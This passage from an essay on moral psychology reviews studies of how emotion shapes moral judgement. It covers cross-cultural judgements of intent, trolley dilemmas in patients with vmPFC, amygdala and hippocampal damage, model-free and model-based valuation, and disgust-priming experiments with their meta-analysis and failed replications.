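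Another set of stories gave the person an excuse for hitting someone. In virtually every society, people largely excused a man who was defending himself or who needed to reach a bucket to put out a fire. Insanity, or the mistaken belief that he was breaking up a fight, made people in Los Angeles judge him much less harshly but made no difference in Yasawa. No society excused a man who sincerely believed it was good to hit weak people to toughen them up. Clark Barrett and colleagues conclude that people everywhere take reasons for action into account in some way, but not in most moral judgements, contrary to what many psychologists had assumed.

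In the Cognition and Culture post *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, the anthropologist Dan Sperber doubts that the ratings can be compared across societies. Words such as "bad" and "punish" may mean different things in different places. The Yasawans gave much the same mild ratings to every act in the first set of stories, and he suspects they thought pointing to the middle of the scale was the proper answer. The theft story also involved strangers, whereas nearly everyone on Yasawa knows everyone else. In a comment, Clark Barrett grants that some or even all of the variation could come from how people interpreted the stories, but defends collecting the data before trying to explain them.

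Sperber's suspicion about the scale can't be the whole explanation, because the same Yasawans distinguished self-defence from an unprovoked blow. Clark Barrett's team mention another possible explanation, that societies in that part of the Pacific discourage speculation about other people's reasons. A Yasawan might then understand that a poisoning was accidental but think it improper to base a verdict on that.

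In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) describe something similar in Madagascar. People there say that incest brings catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, and that the whole community must repair the damage. Astuti and Bloch found that these people still understand the role of intention well, even in cases of incest. They consider both who is to blame and what such an act does to society. Americans also set intention aside in some cases, such as speeding, where a driver who did not notice the limit still has to pay the fine.

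### How one design can produce different moral codes

Cosmides and Tooby describe emotions as fixed programs with open parameters that local experience fills in. For shame, the main parameter is what the neighbours look down on. Eating with the left hand is discreditable in India but not in the United States. An eighteenth-century aristocrat lost his honour if he ignored a public insult, whereas someone who does so today might get credit for restraint. The same mechanism could make all these people ashamed of different things, even if their innate drives were equally strong. For anger, local experience must likewise fill in how much weight a brother or a stranger normally owes a person's interests, and what counts as harm.

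People may also share a tendency to adopt the moral judgements of those around them. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports substantial evidence that people condemn a wrong less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities consider it acceptable. Two societies whose authorities disagree could therefore end up with different moral codes even if their members learn morality in the same way.

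This explains how moral codes can differ better than it explains what they contain. Shame makes people avoid what their neighbours condemn, but the neighbours must have some reason to condemn it. For theft and broken promises, the reason could be anger on behalf of the victim, which may be why so many communities agree about theft. A food taboo has no obvious victim, and people's verdicts on breaking one depended least on whether the person did it on purpose.

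## Sacrificial dilemmas after brain damage

People with damage to the vmPFC play the Iowa card game badly, but their bad play harms only themselves. To find out whether the same damage changes what people think is right, researchers have given patients stories in which harming one person would save several others. Philosophers invented the best known of these sacrificial dilemmas, which involve a runaway trolley. In the switch case, the trolley is heading for five people, and you can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, you are on a bridge over the track, next to a large stranger, and the only way to save the five is to push him off so that his body stops the trolley. Most people would divert the trolley in the first case but would not push the stranger in the second.

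Psychologists call accepting the harm a utilitarian answer, after the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone. They call refusing it a deontological answer, after theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would do more good than harm.

Both cases exchange one life for five, so it is hard to say why the verdicts differ. Pushing the man uses him as a means, while the person on the side track is merely in the way, but this difference may not explain the verdicts. Most people also accept turning the trolley when the side track loops back towards the five and only the body of the person on it would stop the trolley, although this uses someone's body too.

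### Greene's two processes

*An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene, 2001) proposed that people judge the footbridge and switch cases differently because the thought of pushing a man to his death upsets them more than the thought of hitting a switch. In each of two experiments, Joshua Greene and his colleagues at Princeton scanned the brains of nine people as they judged 60 dilemmas. They classed a moral dilemma as "personal" if the act would seriously injure a particular person or group and would not just redirect an existing threat, which makes the footbridge case personal and the switch case impersonal. Personal dilemmas produced more activity in three brain areas that other studies had linked with emotion.

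This activity might only accompany the verdicts rather than cause them, so the team also timed people's answers. People are slow to name the colour of green ink when it spells the word "red", because they read the word automatically. Greene expected a similar delay in anyone who approved of a personal harm despite a feeling against it. People did take longer to approve of personal harms than to disapprove of them, and there was no such difference for impersonal dilemmas.

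Greene developed the dual-process theory of moral judgement from this work. On this theory, automatic emotional responses drive deontological answers, and slower, controlled reasoning drives utilitarian ones. When the two conflict, as in the footbridge case, the emotional response usually determines the answer.

The reaction times turned out not to support the theory. *A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (McGuire, Langdon and colleagues, 2009) found that some of the personal dilemmas gave no good reason for the harm. People rejected these very quickly, which brought down the average time for disapprovals. In the dilemmas with a real conflict, people took no longer to approve than to disapprove.

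In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) accepted this but defended the theory with newer evidence. In a 2008 experiment, his team had people judge dilemmas while doing a second mental task. The task slowed their utilitarian answers but had no effect on the speed of their deontological ones, as we would expect if only utilitarian answers need controlled thought. But without the extra task, the participants who most often gave utilitarian answers gave them faster than deontological ones. For these people, at least, accepting the harm does not seem to have required slowly overriding an emotion, and Greene left this result for future research to explain.

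### Six patients and fifty scenarios

In 2007 Koenigs, Young and colleagues tested what happens to moral judgement when emotion is missing, which scans and reaction times cannot show. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* compared six patients who had lost tissue in the vmPFC on both sides as adults with 12 patients whose brain damage had spared the areas important for emotion, and with 12 healthy people.

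Like the patients Damasio had described, the six had broadly normal intelligence but impaired skin conductance responses to emotional pictures. Their mood was also normal. A neuropsychologist who did not know the purpose of the study used interviews and relatives' reports to rate their everyday capacity for empathy, embarrassment and guilt. All three were severely impaired in five of the six patients.

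Everyone read 50 scenarios and answered yes or no to a question of the form "Would you … in order to …?" Eighteen scenarios had no moral content, 11 were impersonal moral dilemmas and 21 were personal ones. Koenigs and colleagues then divided the personal scenarios by how much the comparison groups agreed. In eight "low-conflict" scenarios, such as abandoning your baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, nearly everyone in those groups gave the same answer. The other 13 were "high-conflict", such as smothering your baby to save several people.

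| Scenarios | Number | Patients' odds of saying yes, relative to healthy people | Relative to patients with other brain damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-moral | 18 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Impersonal | 11 | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Personal, all | 21 | 2.81 | 3.30 |
| Personal, high-conflict | 13 | 4.70 | 5.38 |
| Personal, low-conflict | 8 | both groups refused | both groups refused |

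If healthy people accepted a harm a third of the time (odds of 1 to 2), an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that the vmPFC patients accepted it 70% of the time (odds of 4.7 to 2), or about twice as often. Greene treats the odds ratio as a ratio of frequencies when he writes that these patients made about five times as many utilitarian judgements as the comparison groups.

In all 13 high-conflict scenarios, a larger share of the vmPFC patients than of either comparison group accepted the harm. Other laboratories have found the same tendency. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several studies in which patients with vmPFC damage or frontal brain injuries gave more utilitarian answers to dilemmas of this kind. In one of them, vmPFC patients also showed less skin conductance than usual while considering personal dilemmas.

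### Equally upsetting cases that the patients judged normally

Ten healthy people rated how emotional the proposed acts were on a scale from 1 to 7. Personal acts averaged 5.9 and impersonal ones 3.0, but low-conflict and high-conflict personal acts did not differ significantly. Abandoning a baby for convenience was about as upsetting to think about as smothering one to save others. Yet the vmPFC patients rejected every low-conflict act, just as healthy people did.

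The patients' normal judgements in these cases indicate that people can see that an upsetting act is wrong without a normal emotional response. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on rules they still knew, one against harming people and another in favour of saving as many as possible. Neither rule supports abandoning a baby to avoid trouble. The two rules conflict over smothering a baby to save others, and the team thinks emotion normally determines people's judgement in that case.

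Koenigs and colleagues therefore claim only that emotion is necessary for normal judgements in "a selective set of moral dilemmas". This is much weaker than Prinz's view that every moral judgement requires emotion. The low-conflict results could support Price's view, since the patients seem to have recognised wrongdoing without the usual feelings.

A sentimentalist has two replies. First, the patients' emotions were blunted, not absent. When other people make them unfair offers of money, vmPFC patients get angrier than healthy people and turn down more of the offers. Second, the patients had grown up with healthy brains, so they may have learned the rules through emotion and later applied them without it, as Adam Smith would have expected. The best test of this second reply is damage early in life. Taber-Thomas and colleagues, cited in the amygdala study described below, report that early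 prefrontal damage impairs the development of moral judgement.

The wording of the question also limits what these results show, because "Would you smother your baby?" is about what people would do. A patient could say yes and still think it wrong, or say no because he knows he couldn't go through with it.

The patients' normal answers to impersonal dilemmas also don't show much about cases like the switch. Many of the impersonal dilemmas involve no deaths, and one is about whether to keep the cash from a lost wallet. They may have seemed less emotional because less was at stake, rather than because the harm was less direct.

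### The value of an action and the value of its outcome

According to the dual-process theory, emotion makes people reluctant to push the man, and reasoning leads them to favour saving the five. But if Hume was right that reason alone can't motivate anyone, the wish to save the five depends on valence as much as the horror of pushing does.

In 2013 Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett each applied to morality a distinction from the study of learning that allows for this. van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022), in *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, explain how it works. A learner can give an action a value because of the rewards and punishments that followed it in the past. This method is called model-free, because it uses no model of what the action will cause this time. A simple version of the update is

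Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)]

where Q(a) is the value of action a, and r and α are the reward and the learning rate, as in temporal-difference learning. Suppose a boy shoves other children three times and gets a punishment worth −10 each time. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of shoving falls from 0 to −5, then to −7.5 and −8.75. Years later the thought of shoving someone may still have a value of −8.75, whatever good it would do.

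The alternative is to predict what an action would cause and evaluate that. This is model-based learning, and the value of an action is then

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the person does a, U(o) is how good or bad that outcome is, and the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. If each death counts as −1 and the results are certain, pushing the man is worth −1 and doing nothing is worth −5, so pushing is better by 4.

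The table below adds the two values together. The numbers are invented.

| Choice | Value of the action | Value of the outcome, compared with doing nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the switch to save five | 0 | +4 | +4 |
| Push the man to save five | −8.75 | +4 | −4.75 |
| Push the man to save 100 | −8.75 | +99 | +90.25 |

This reproduces the usual verdicts in the switch and footbridge cases. It also fits the finding that people become more willing to sacrifice someone as the number of lives saved goes up. If damage to the vmPFC weakened the value of the action but not the value of the outcome, patients would push the man to save five.

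Both columns contain valence, meaning a signal that steers choice, and a person may feel both. The conflict is between two ways of evaluating an act, and reasoning is used to predict the outcome. Unlike Sotala's model, this one can predict that less emotional people give more utilitarian answers, provided that the values of actions in particular are weaker in them.

*Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* provides some direct evidence that people learn about harm in the model-free way. Participants learned which choices would spare themselves or someone else pain. When they repeated a choice that had spared the other person, activity rose in the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a region at the front of the brain. It did not rise in the same way when they repeated a choice that had spared themselves. Hardly anyone has been punished for killing,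 however, so in the footbridge case the value would have to carry over from milder acts, such as shoving, or come from what people have been taught.

Something in the brain must also combine the two values. After an experiment with Amitai Shenhav, Greene himself proposed that the vmPFC does this. *An emotion regulation role of ventromedial prefrontal cortex in moral judgment* (Hu and Jiang, 2014) describes the experiment, in which participants judged how upsetting each option in a dilemma was, how much good it would do, or how acceptable it was overall. The vmPFC was most active when they judged overall acceptability.

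Hu and Jiang object that if the vmPFC only combined signals, damage to it would let the raw aversion to killing act directly on the judgement, and patients would refuse more often. This assumes that the aversion can bypass the vmPFC. If it can't, damage would block the aversion, but it should also block the value of the five lives.

They propose that the vmPFC generates the aversion by comparing the act with a principle such as "do not kill innocent people", and can later reduce it in view of the good the act would do. This would explain why patients feel too little aversion to killing but cannot calm their anger at an unfair offer. The proposal is also somewhat favourable to rationalists, because the brain would have to register that the act breaks a moral principle before the emotion arose.

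### Patients who refuse to sacrifice anyone

In *The Cognitive Neuroscience of Moral Judgment and Decision-Making*, Greene and Young (2020) write that the amygdala, a structure deep in each temporal lobe, is crucial for learning to link stimuli with reward and punishment. In Shenhav and Greene's experiment, greater amygdala activity was associated with fewer utilitarian answers. So if the dual-process theory is right, people with a damaged amygdala should be more willing to push the man.

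van Honk and colleagues found the opposite. They studied five people in Namaqualand, a rural part of South Africa, with Urbach-Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder. It had calcified the basolateral part of the amygdala on both sides and left the central part intact. The five and 11 healthy people from the same area judged Koenigs's 50 scenarios in Afrikaans.

On dilemmas that required sacrificing a life, the patients' share of yes answers was 61 percentage points lower than the healthy people's, and even the most willing patient said yes less often than the least willing healthy person. All the healthy people would hit the switch to save five, but none of the patients would. All but one of the healthy people accepted killing one person in a vaccine test to save millions, while none of the patients did. The two groups gave similar answers to scenarios without moral content.

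In interviews afterwards, the patients showed that they understood the harm their refusal would cause. Four of the five said they could not make the sacrifice because it was too distressing or painful. Van Honk and colleagues quote the words "hurts too much". The fifth patient could only say that refusing felt best.

In experiments on rats and mice, the basolateral amygdala supports choices based on expected outcomes, while the central amygdala supports habitual ones. Van Honk and colleagues infer from this that their patients could no longer use the value of the outcome and relied on the value of the action. The result therefore supports Cushman and Crockett's division better than Greene's original one, under which damage to an emotional structure should weaken people's objection to causing harm.

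The fit is imperfect, though, because hitting a switch has an action value of 0 in the table above, so people who had only action values would have no reason to refuse. These patients refused anyway, and their answers were at least as unusual in impersonal dilemmas as in personal ones. Van Honk and colleagues could reply that the bad value belongs to killing and not to the movement of an arm. But a person has to predict the outcome of hitting a switch to recognise it as killing, and the death of the one man must still have seemed bad to the patients. They seem to have lacked something narrower than outcome value in general. They cared about the person they would kill, and saving the others did not outweigh his death.

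Van Honk and colleagues also speculate that such patients do not routinely distinguish between themselves and others, because in an earlier experiment the patients invested twice as much money in strangers as healthy people did. Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, found that the generosity of people with this damage falls more steeply than usual as the recipient becomes more socially distant. This finding is hard to reconcile with the speculation, although Kalenscher and colleagues also think the basolateral amygdala has a model-based role.

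Damage to the hippocampus, which people use to remember events and imagine scenes, has a similar effect. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) tested five men who had lost part of the hippocampus on both sides to brain inflammation. The patients said yes to high-conflict dilemmas 34% of the time, compared with 65% for 11 healthy men. The two groups did not differ on the other scenarios.

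These patients said they had followed a gut feeling against harming anyone. The healthy men described a similar feeling, but then thought about the lives they would save, often picturing the scene in detail. Most of the patients had not pictured the high-conflict scenes more vividly than other scenes. McCormick and colleagues suggest that the patients followed their feeling against killing because they could not imagine the rescue.

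This result fits both theories, as McCormick and colleagues recognise. A supporter of Greene could argue that the patients' emotional response was intact and they could not override it, and a supporter of Cushman and Crockett that the patients could not construct the outcome and so could not value it. The skin conductance readings do little to decide between the theories. They were higher in the patients for every type of scenario, including one about harvesting turnips, so the patients may have been tense about the whole test.

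All these groups are tiny, and how abnormal the patients look depends heavily on which healthy people they are compared with. McCormick and colleagues report that Koenigs's vmPFC patients said yes to 70.5% of the high-conflict dilemmas. McCormick's healthy volunteers said yes to 65%, so the vmPFC patients would have looked almost normal next to them. The vmPFC and hippocampal patients differ greatly from each other, but how far each group departs from normal is uncertain.

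Other studies of hippocampal damage have had different results. Craver and colleagues found no general abnormality in patients whose damage included the hippocampus, though a minority gave far *more* utilitarian answers. McCormick and colleagues point out that Craver's team asked what was morally acceptable, whereas their own study asked what participants would do. The patients may find it harder to imagine doing the harm themselves than to say whether it would be permissible.

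### Judging for yourself and for others

A drug experiment bears on the same distinction. In *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm*, Martinez, Chou and colleagues (2024) gave healthy young adults a small dose of the anti-anxiety drug lorazepam on one day and a placebo on another. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. In a first study of 41 people, the drug raised acceptance of personal harms from 34% to 40%.

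In a second study, 31 people answered two questions about each dilemma. The drug raised acceptance from 40% to 48% when they were asked whether the harm was morally permissible "for you", but acceptance stayed at about 51% when they were asked whether it was permissible for other people. Martinez and colleagues conclude that reducing negative emotion changes moral choice but not moral judgement.

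If this is right, emotion affects what people are prepared to do more than what they think is wrong, and the vmPFC patients' answers to "Would you …?" may not have been moral judgements. But both of Martinez's questions were about permissibility, so both required a judgement, one about the participant and one about somebody else. The results are also fragile. In the second study, the "for you" answers increased most for impersonal dilemmas, although in the first study the drug had if anything reduced acceptance of those. Neither change was statistically significant, and the researchers had not registered their plans in advance.

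Other drugs complicate the idea that calming people makes them more utilitarian. Martinez and colleagues cite a study in which people gave fewer utilitarian answers on propranolol, which slows the heart and lowers arousal. They also mention that lorazepam might work by reducing empathy instead of anxiety.

### Dementia and the loss of social emotion

The behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia destroys parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, including the vmPFC, and often makes people tactless and unfeeling before their memory fails. In *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, Capitani, Lozzi and colleagues (2026) review 17 studies, 12 of which include patients with this dementia, and conclude that these patients are consistently biased towards utilitarian choices because their emotional responses have collapsed. Patients with Alzheimer's disease usually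 keep their aversion to harming people even as their memory and reasoning decline.

Frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease both damage thinking, so general mental decline can't easily explain why only frontotemporal dementia makes people more willing to harm. In one study that compared the two, patients with frontotemporal dementia were more willing to harm someone in a personal dilemma and less aroused by it, but did not differ on an impersonal dilemma. The Alzheimer's results fit less well with McCormick's account. Because Alzheimer's disease damages the hippocampus early, that account might lead us to expect these patients to refuse more often than healthy people, but the review describes their aversion to harm as preserved, not heightened.

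The results of individual studies are more mixed than the review's summary. In one of the larger studies, 26 patients with frontotemporal dementia made normal choices, but 61.5% of them reported feeling "extremely good" after deciding high-conflict cases. If those feelings produced the decisions, we would expect the patients' decisions to have changed along with their feelings. In another study, 13 patients gave more utilitarian answers to low-conflict personal dilemmas, the type that Koenigs's patients had judged normally. Dementia spreads through the brain and can erode people's knowledge of social norms, so these patients may have lost the rules that Koenigs's patients relied on.

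Compared with healthy people, patients with this dementia also judged attempted harm more leniently and accidental harm more severely. A general loss of disapproval would have made them more lenient about both. Part of their difficulty seems to be in combining what someone intended with what happened.

### Fast answers of both kinds

Christensen and Gomila (2026), in *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, argue that psychologists should give up the dual-process theory. Greene's original dilemmas differed in many ways besides how personal the harm was, such as whether the victim would have died anyway and whether the person deciding would benefit. Christensen and Gomila wrote a new set that varied these features systematically. People rated each act from 1 ("I don't do it") to 7 ("I do it").

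Participants answered faster near either end of the scale than near the middle, whether the harm was personal or impersonal. Firm utilitarian answers took no longer than firm deontological ones. Christensen and Gomila conclude that slow answers reflect conflict, not a switch from emotion to reasoning. Another group of participants found personal and impersonal dilemmas equally arousing once the stories were better matched. But people refused the harm more often when a dilemma was more arousing, which agrees with the half of Greene's proposal that links emotion to refusal.

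They also describe an experiment by Ugazio and colleagues in which disgust made people accept harm less often and anger made them accept it more often. This is a more serious problem for Greene, because it shows that a utilitarian answer can come from emotion. The woman whose brother left their mother stranded might be more willing to sacrifice him while she was furious, even if she hadn't reasoned any harder about the lives she would save.

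Christensen and Gomila prefer a single process in which emotion and thought both contribute to every judgement, in varying degrees. But their timing results do not rule out separate values for actions and outcomes. If the two values agree, or one is much larger than the other, a person should answer quickly. Answers should be slow only when the values conflict and are close in size. Their proposal is also less specific about which brain damage should change which answers. *Are people really less moral in their foreign language?* describes the dual-process model as controversial but broadly in line with much of the evidence, and reports the view that the model is more incomplete than incorrect.

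### Whether "utilitarian" answers show concern for others

A utilitarian philosopher who would push the man should also want to help distant strangers, since everyone's welfare counts equally. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* describes research that tested for this connection. People who accept sacrifices in dilemmas were no more willing than others to give money to the poor in other countries, reject favouritism towards compatriots or identify with all of humanity, and in some comparisons they were less willing. People who have given a kidney to a stranger, a highly impartial act, tend to have a larger right amygdala and more empathic concern than average.

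So people can reach the same answer in different ways. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* distinguishes people who overcome a strong aversion to harm from people who barely have one. *Cold or calculating?* found both types. Utilitarian answers correlated with enjoying effortful thought and with psychoticism, a personality trait that involves low empathy and antisocial tendencies. Only psychoticism correlated with weaker activity in the subgenual cingulate, a region linked to guilt and concern for others. The link between low empathy and utilitarian answers is also why researchers have given such dilemmas to psychopathic offenders.

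The vmPFC patients seem to hardly have the feeling, but McCormick and colleagues note that there are no data on the strategies they used to reach their answers. They may have cared about the five, or simply counted them. Some patients with frontotemporal dementia do seem to care. In one small study in Capitani's review, seven patients explained their choices mainly by kindness, altruism and obeying rules. *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* describes it as puzzling that researchers trace such answers to a lack of feeling for others, when utilitarianism is supposed to express concern for everyone's happiness.

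Weak aversion to harm therefore more readily explains why someone would accept the sacrifice than why they would think it right. Brain damage is also an imprecise way to study emotion, because it is permanent and usually affects memory, imagination or self-control as well. Experimenters can instead induce an emotion in healthy people for a few minutes and see whether their moral judgements change, and many have tried this with disgust.

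## Disgust experiments and their replications

Many of these experimenters wanted to test the theory in Haidt's (2001) *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* that moral reasoning usually comes after the judgement. Until then, most psychologists who studied morality had followed Lawrence Kohlberg. He interviewed people about dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug that might save his dying wife, and concluded that conscious reasoning produces moral judgements.

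Haidt calls his alternative the social intuitionist model. When someone hears what another person did, a verdict comes to mind suddenly, without her being aware of any steps that led to it. Haidt calls this a moral intuition, and his definition includes an "affective valence". If asked for her reasons, she argues like a lawyer defending a client rather than a judge looking for the truth.

The model is social because Haidt thinks people mostly change each other's minds rather than their own. Suppose the woman whose brother left their mother stranded complains to a friend. The friend condemns him at once, simply because she likes the woman. If she also likes the brother, she may suggest that he was ill. Haidt thinks that if this changes the woman's mind, it does so by making her feel sorry for her brother. He accepts that people sometimes reason their way to a verdict alone, but expects this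 to be rare and mainly to happen when the first intuition is weak. He presents the model as a plausible proposal, not an established fact, and does not claim that people *ought* to judge this way.

It is hard to tell from interviews whether people's beliefs or their gut feelings come first. Elliot Turiel and his colleagues found that people who opposed abortion generally believed that life begins at conception, and thought this belief led to the moral judgement. Haidt replies that a gut feeling against abortion could just as well produce the belief.

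A fast intuition also doesn't have to be an emotion. Haidt says that intuition and reasoning are both kinds of cognition, and Price could have accepted that the verdict comes before the reasoning.

### Julie and Mark

Haidt's best-known evidence comes from a story that Sotala also uses, in which a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex and feel closer afterwards. When people see that the story has ruled out their reasons for condemning the pair, many say something like "I don't know, I can't explain it, I just know it's ..." Haidt calls it moral dumbfounding when people hold on to a moral judgement while admitting that they can't support it.

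In an earlier study, Haidt, Koller and Dias asked Americans and Brazilians about other offensive acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog or cleaning a toilet with the national flag. Most participants said nobody was hurt, but they usually called the acts wrong. Their reports of how much watching the acts would bother them predicted their verdicts better than their answers about harm did. But this is a correlation, and watching an act may bother people because they think it is wrong.

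Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, reply that participants do have reasons. Someone who is convinced that incest damages families may not believe the researcher's statement that the siblings came to no harm, and her verdict then rests on a belief about harm that the researcher has refused to count. Stanley, Yin and Sinnott-Armstrong (2019), in *A reason-based explanation for moral dumbfounding*, also argue that participants have reasons, since people can object to a risk even when no harm results, as most of us do when a drunk driver gets home safely.

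The original dumbfounding study was never published, and Royzman and colleagues say they failed to replicate it, according to *Moral Dumbfounding*, a set of lecture notes on the debate. The notes also quote Haidt and Bjorklund on a second experiment, in which half the participants had to do an attention task at the same time. The task made them more dumbfounded but did not change their verdicts. McHugh and colleagues found further evidence of such an effect in 2023.

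This suggests that finding reasons takes effort even though giving the verdict does not. That fits Haidt's model, but it would also fit a rationalist one. A distracted adult can still say that seven eights are fifty-six, because she worked it out or learned it long ago, but she may struggle to explain why. Dumbfounding is evidence about people's access to their reasons, so an experimenter who wants to find out whether emotion produces the verdict has to change the emotion.

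### Hypnosis, bad smells and a bitter drink

*Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) explains why disgust seemed the best emotion to use. Anger usually includes the thought that somebody has done something wrong, so if angry people judge more harshly, that thought might be responsible. People can feel disgust without that thought, for example at rotting food.

Thalia Wheatley and Haidt published the first such experiments in 2005. They hypnotised people to feel "a brief pang of disgust" whenever they read a particular word, either "take" or "often". The participants then read stories about wrongs such as bribery and shoplifting, and half of the stories contained their word. They judged the same act to be worse when the story included that word.

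The second experiment added a story about a student-council representative who chooses discussion topics that will interest people. Participants judged even this representative more harshly when the story contained their word. Avramova and Inbar considered this arguably the strongest experimental evidence that emotion can moralise an innocent act.

In 2008 Simone Schnall, Haidt and two colleagues tried more ordinary sources of disgust. Participants judged wrongdoing near a novelty "fart spray", at a filthy desk, after writing about a disgusting experience, or after watching a man search a revolting toilet in the film *Trainspotting*. The smell made judgements harsher, but the other three did so only among people who said they pay close attention to their bodies. That year Schnall, Benton and Harvey also reported that people judged more leniently after making sentences from words about cleanliness,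 or if they washed their hands after the toilet scene.

In *A Bad Taste in the Mouth* (2011), Eskine, Kacinik and the sentimentalist philosopher Jesse Prinz gave people a bitter herbal drink, a sweet one or water.

Landy and Goodwin calculated the effects in the table as d, the difference between two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual ratings vary. If ratings follow a bell curve and d is 1.16, a randomly chosen disgusted participant will be harsher than a randomly chosen comparison participant 79% of the time. If d is 0.11, this falls to 53%.

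| Experiment | Source of disgust | Participants | Effect on moral judgements (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheatley and Haidt, first | Hypnosis | 45 | 0.53 |
| Wheatley and Haidt, second | Hypnosis | 63 | 0.25 (0.81 for the blameless student) |
| Schnall, Haidt and colleagues, first | Smell | 120 | 0.75 |
| Second | Dirty desk | 43 | 0.13 |
| Third | Memory | 69 | 0.04 |
| Fourth | Film | 133 | 0.27 |
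| Schnall, Benton and Harvey, second | Film, with or without hand-washing | 43 | 0.85 |
| Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz | Bitter drink | 54 | 1.16 |

The effect on the blameless student was larger than the effect on the real wrongs in the same experiment. But d only measures how far the ratings moved relative to how much they varied. If nearly everyone rates an act as perfectly fine, a small shift can produce a large d, even if hardly anyone comes to think the act is wrong.

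### Fifty experiments together

Landy and Goodwin collected every experiment they could find in which people made moral judgements while feeling disgust from an unrelated source. Fifty experiments, 19 of them unpublished, tested whether disgust amplified these judgements. The average effect was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.19. This is statistically significant but accounts for only about 0.3% of the variation in moral judgements.

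The published experiments had an average effect size of 0.17, and the unpublished ones 0.03. Small published experiments also tended to report larger effects than big ones, as we would expect if researchers had left small experiments with disappointing results unpublished. Landy and Goodwin used a standard correction that estimates how many results are missing and fills them in. It added ten experiments to the published ones and reduced their average to −0.01. Nobody can know whether those ten exist, but the unpublished experiments that Landy and Goodwin did obtain also had an average effect close to zero.

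Even 0.11 may be too high, because the methods may have produced disapproval along with disgust. Viewers of the *Trainspotting* scene may disapprove of the man, a drug addict looking for his drugs. Someone at a greasy desk may be annoyed with the experimenter for not cleaning it. Landy and Goodwin therefore treat 0.11 as an upper limit. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small, an experimenter would need about 2,600 participants, far more than any study in the table had.

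For acts that break no moral rule, the average effect across 13 experiments was larger, at 0.21. The three largest effects came from experiments with 63 people or fewer, including the hypnosis experiment. Two unpublished experiments, each with more than 300 people, found effects of 0.07 and 0.12, though another with 218 people found 0.41. Landy and Goodwin call the evidence preliminary.

Schnall, Haidt and colleagues disputed this reading in *Landy and Goodwin (2015) Confirmed Most of Our Findings Then Drew the Wrong Conclusions*, and Landy and Goodwin answered in *Our Conclusions Were Tentative, But Appropriate*. The pooled results offer some support to Schnall's side. The average effect before correction was above zero, and disgusting tastes and smells had a larger effect (about 0.5) than pictures. The bitter drink produced the largest of the taste and smell effects, so it mattered a good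 deal whether other laboratories could reproduce that result.

### Repeating the bitter drink

*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment* (Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, 2020) reports 11 replication attempts with 1,137 participants in the United States and Europe. As in the original study, participants swallowed their drink like a shot, then rated on a scale from 0 to 100 how wrong six acts were, including eating one's dead dog, shoplifting and sex between second cousins. They had a second drink halfway through the ratings.

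The average rating was 70.7 after the bitter drink, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the sweet drink. In one of the team's analyses, people judged more harshly after the bitter drink than after water, but those who had the sweet drink were just as harsh, so disgust is an unlikely explanation. The bitter drink did disgust people, who rated it 5.8 out of 7 for disgustingness, compared with 1.4 for water.

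The original team found the effect mainly in their 19 political conservatives. Ghelfi and colleagues compared 142 conservatives, and those who had the bitter drink were on average slightly *more* lenient than those who had the sweet one.

The replication had weaknesses too. About 42% of the participants whose guesses the team could check had worked out at least part of the hypothesis by the end. People who condemned one act were not especially likely to condemn the others, so the average of the six ratings is a rough measure of how harshly someone judges. But the original study used the same six stories and reported a very large effect with a twentieth as many participants.

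Nick Brown, who checks published research for errors, later obtained the original data. He writes in the blog post *From the GRIM archive* (2025) that he reproduced the main result. He also found that participants had rated how appalling each act was, which the published article does not mention, and that the drinks had no significant effect on those ratings. Only six of the people who had the bitter drink were conservatives.

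### Repeating the cleanliness experiments

David Johnson, Felix Cheung and Brent Donnellan repeated both cleanliness experiments with students in Michigan, using materials that Schnall had approved. In the first, with 208 students, the average rating was 6.48 without the cleanliness words and 6.45 with them, on a scale from 0 to 9. In the second, with 126 students, the average was 5.65 out of 7 whether or not they had washed their hands. According to Landy and Goodwin, the hand-washing replication had a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

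Schnall (2014) replied in *Clean Data* that many of the Michigan students had given the highest possible rating. In the group without the cleanliness words, 38% of ratings in the first replication were at the top of the scale, compared with 28% in her own experiment. The scale's upper limit could have hidden a real difference between the groups if people would otherwise have given higher ratings. She added that students in the American Midwest might be more conservative than her British participants, and that other researchers had replicated the first experiment with effects of 0.47 and 0.48.

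A ceiling of this kind can hide an effect, but Johnson and his colleagues removed every top rating and still found no difference between the groups. That check could miss an effect if cleanliness worked by lowering some ratings from 9 to 8. This does not seem to have happened, because their figures for the first experiment imply that about 39% of the ratings in the cleanliness group were at the top too. The scale was also sensitive enough to show that women judged more harshly than men.

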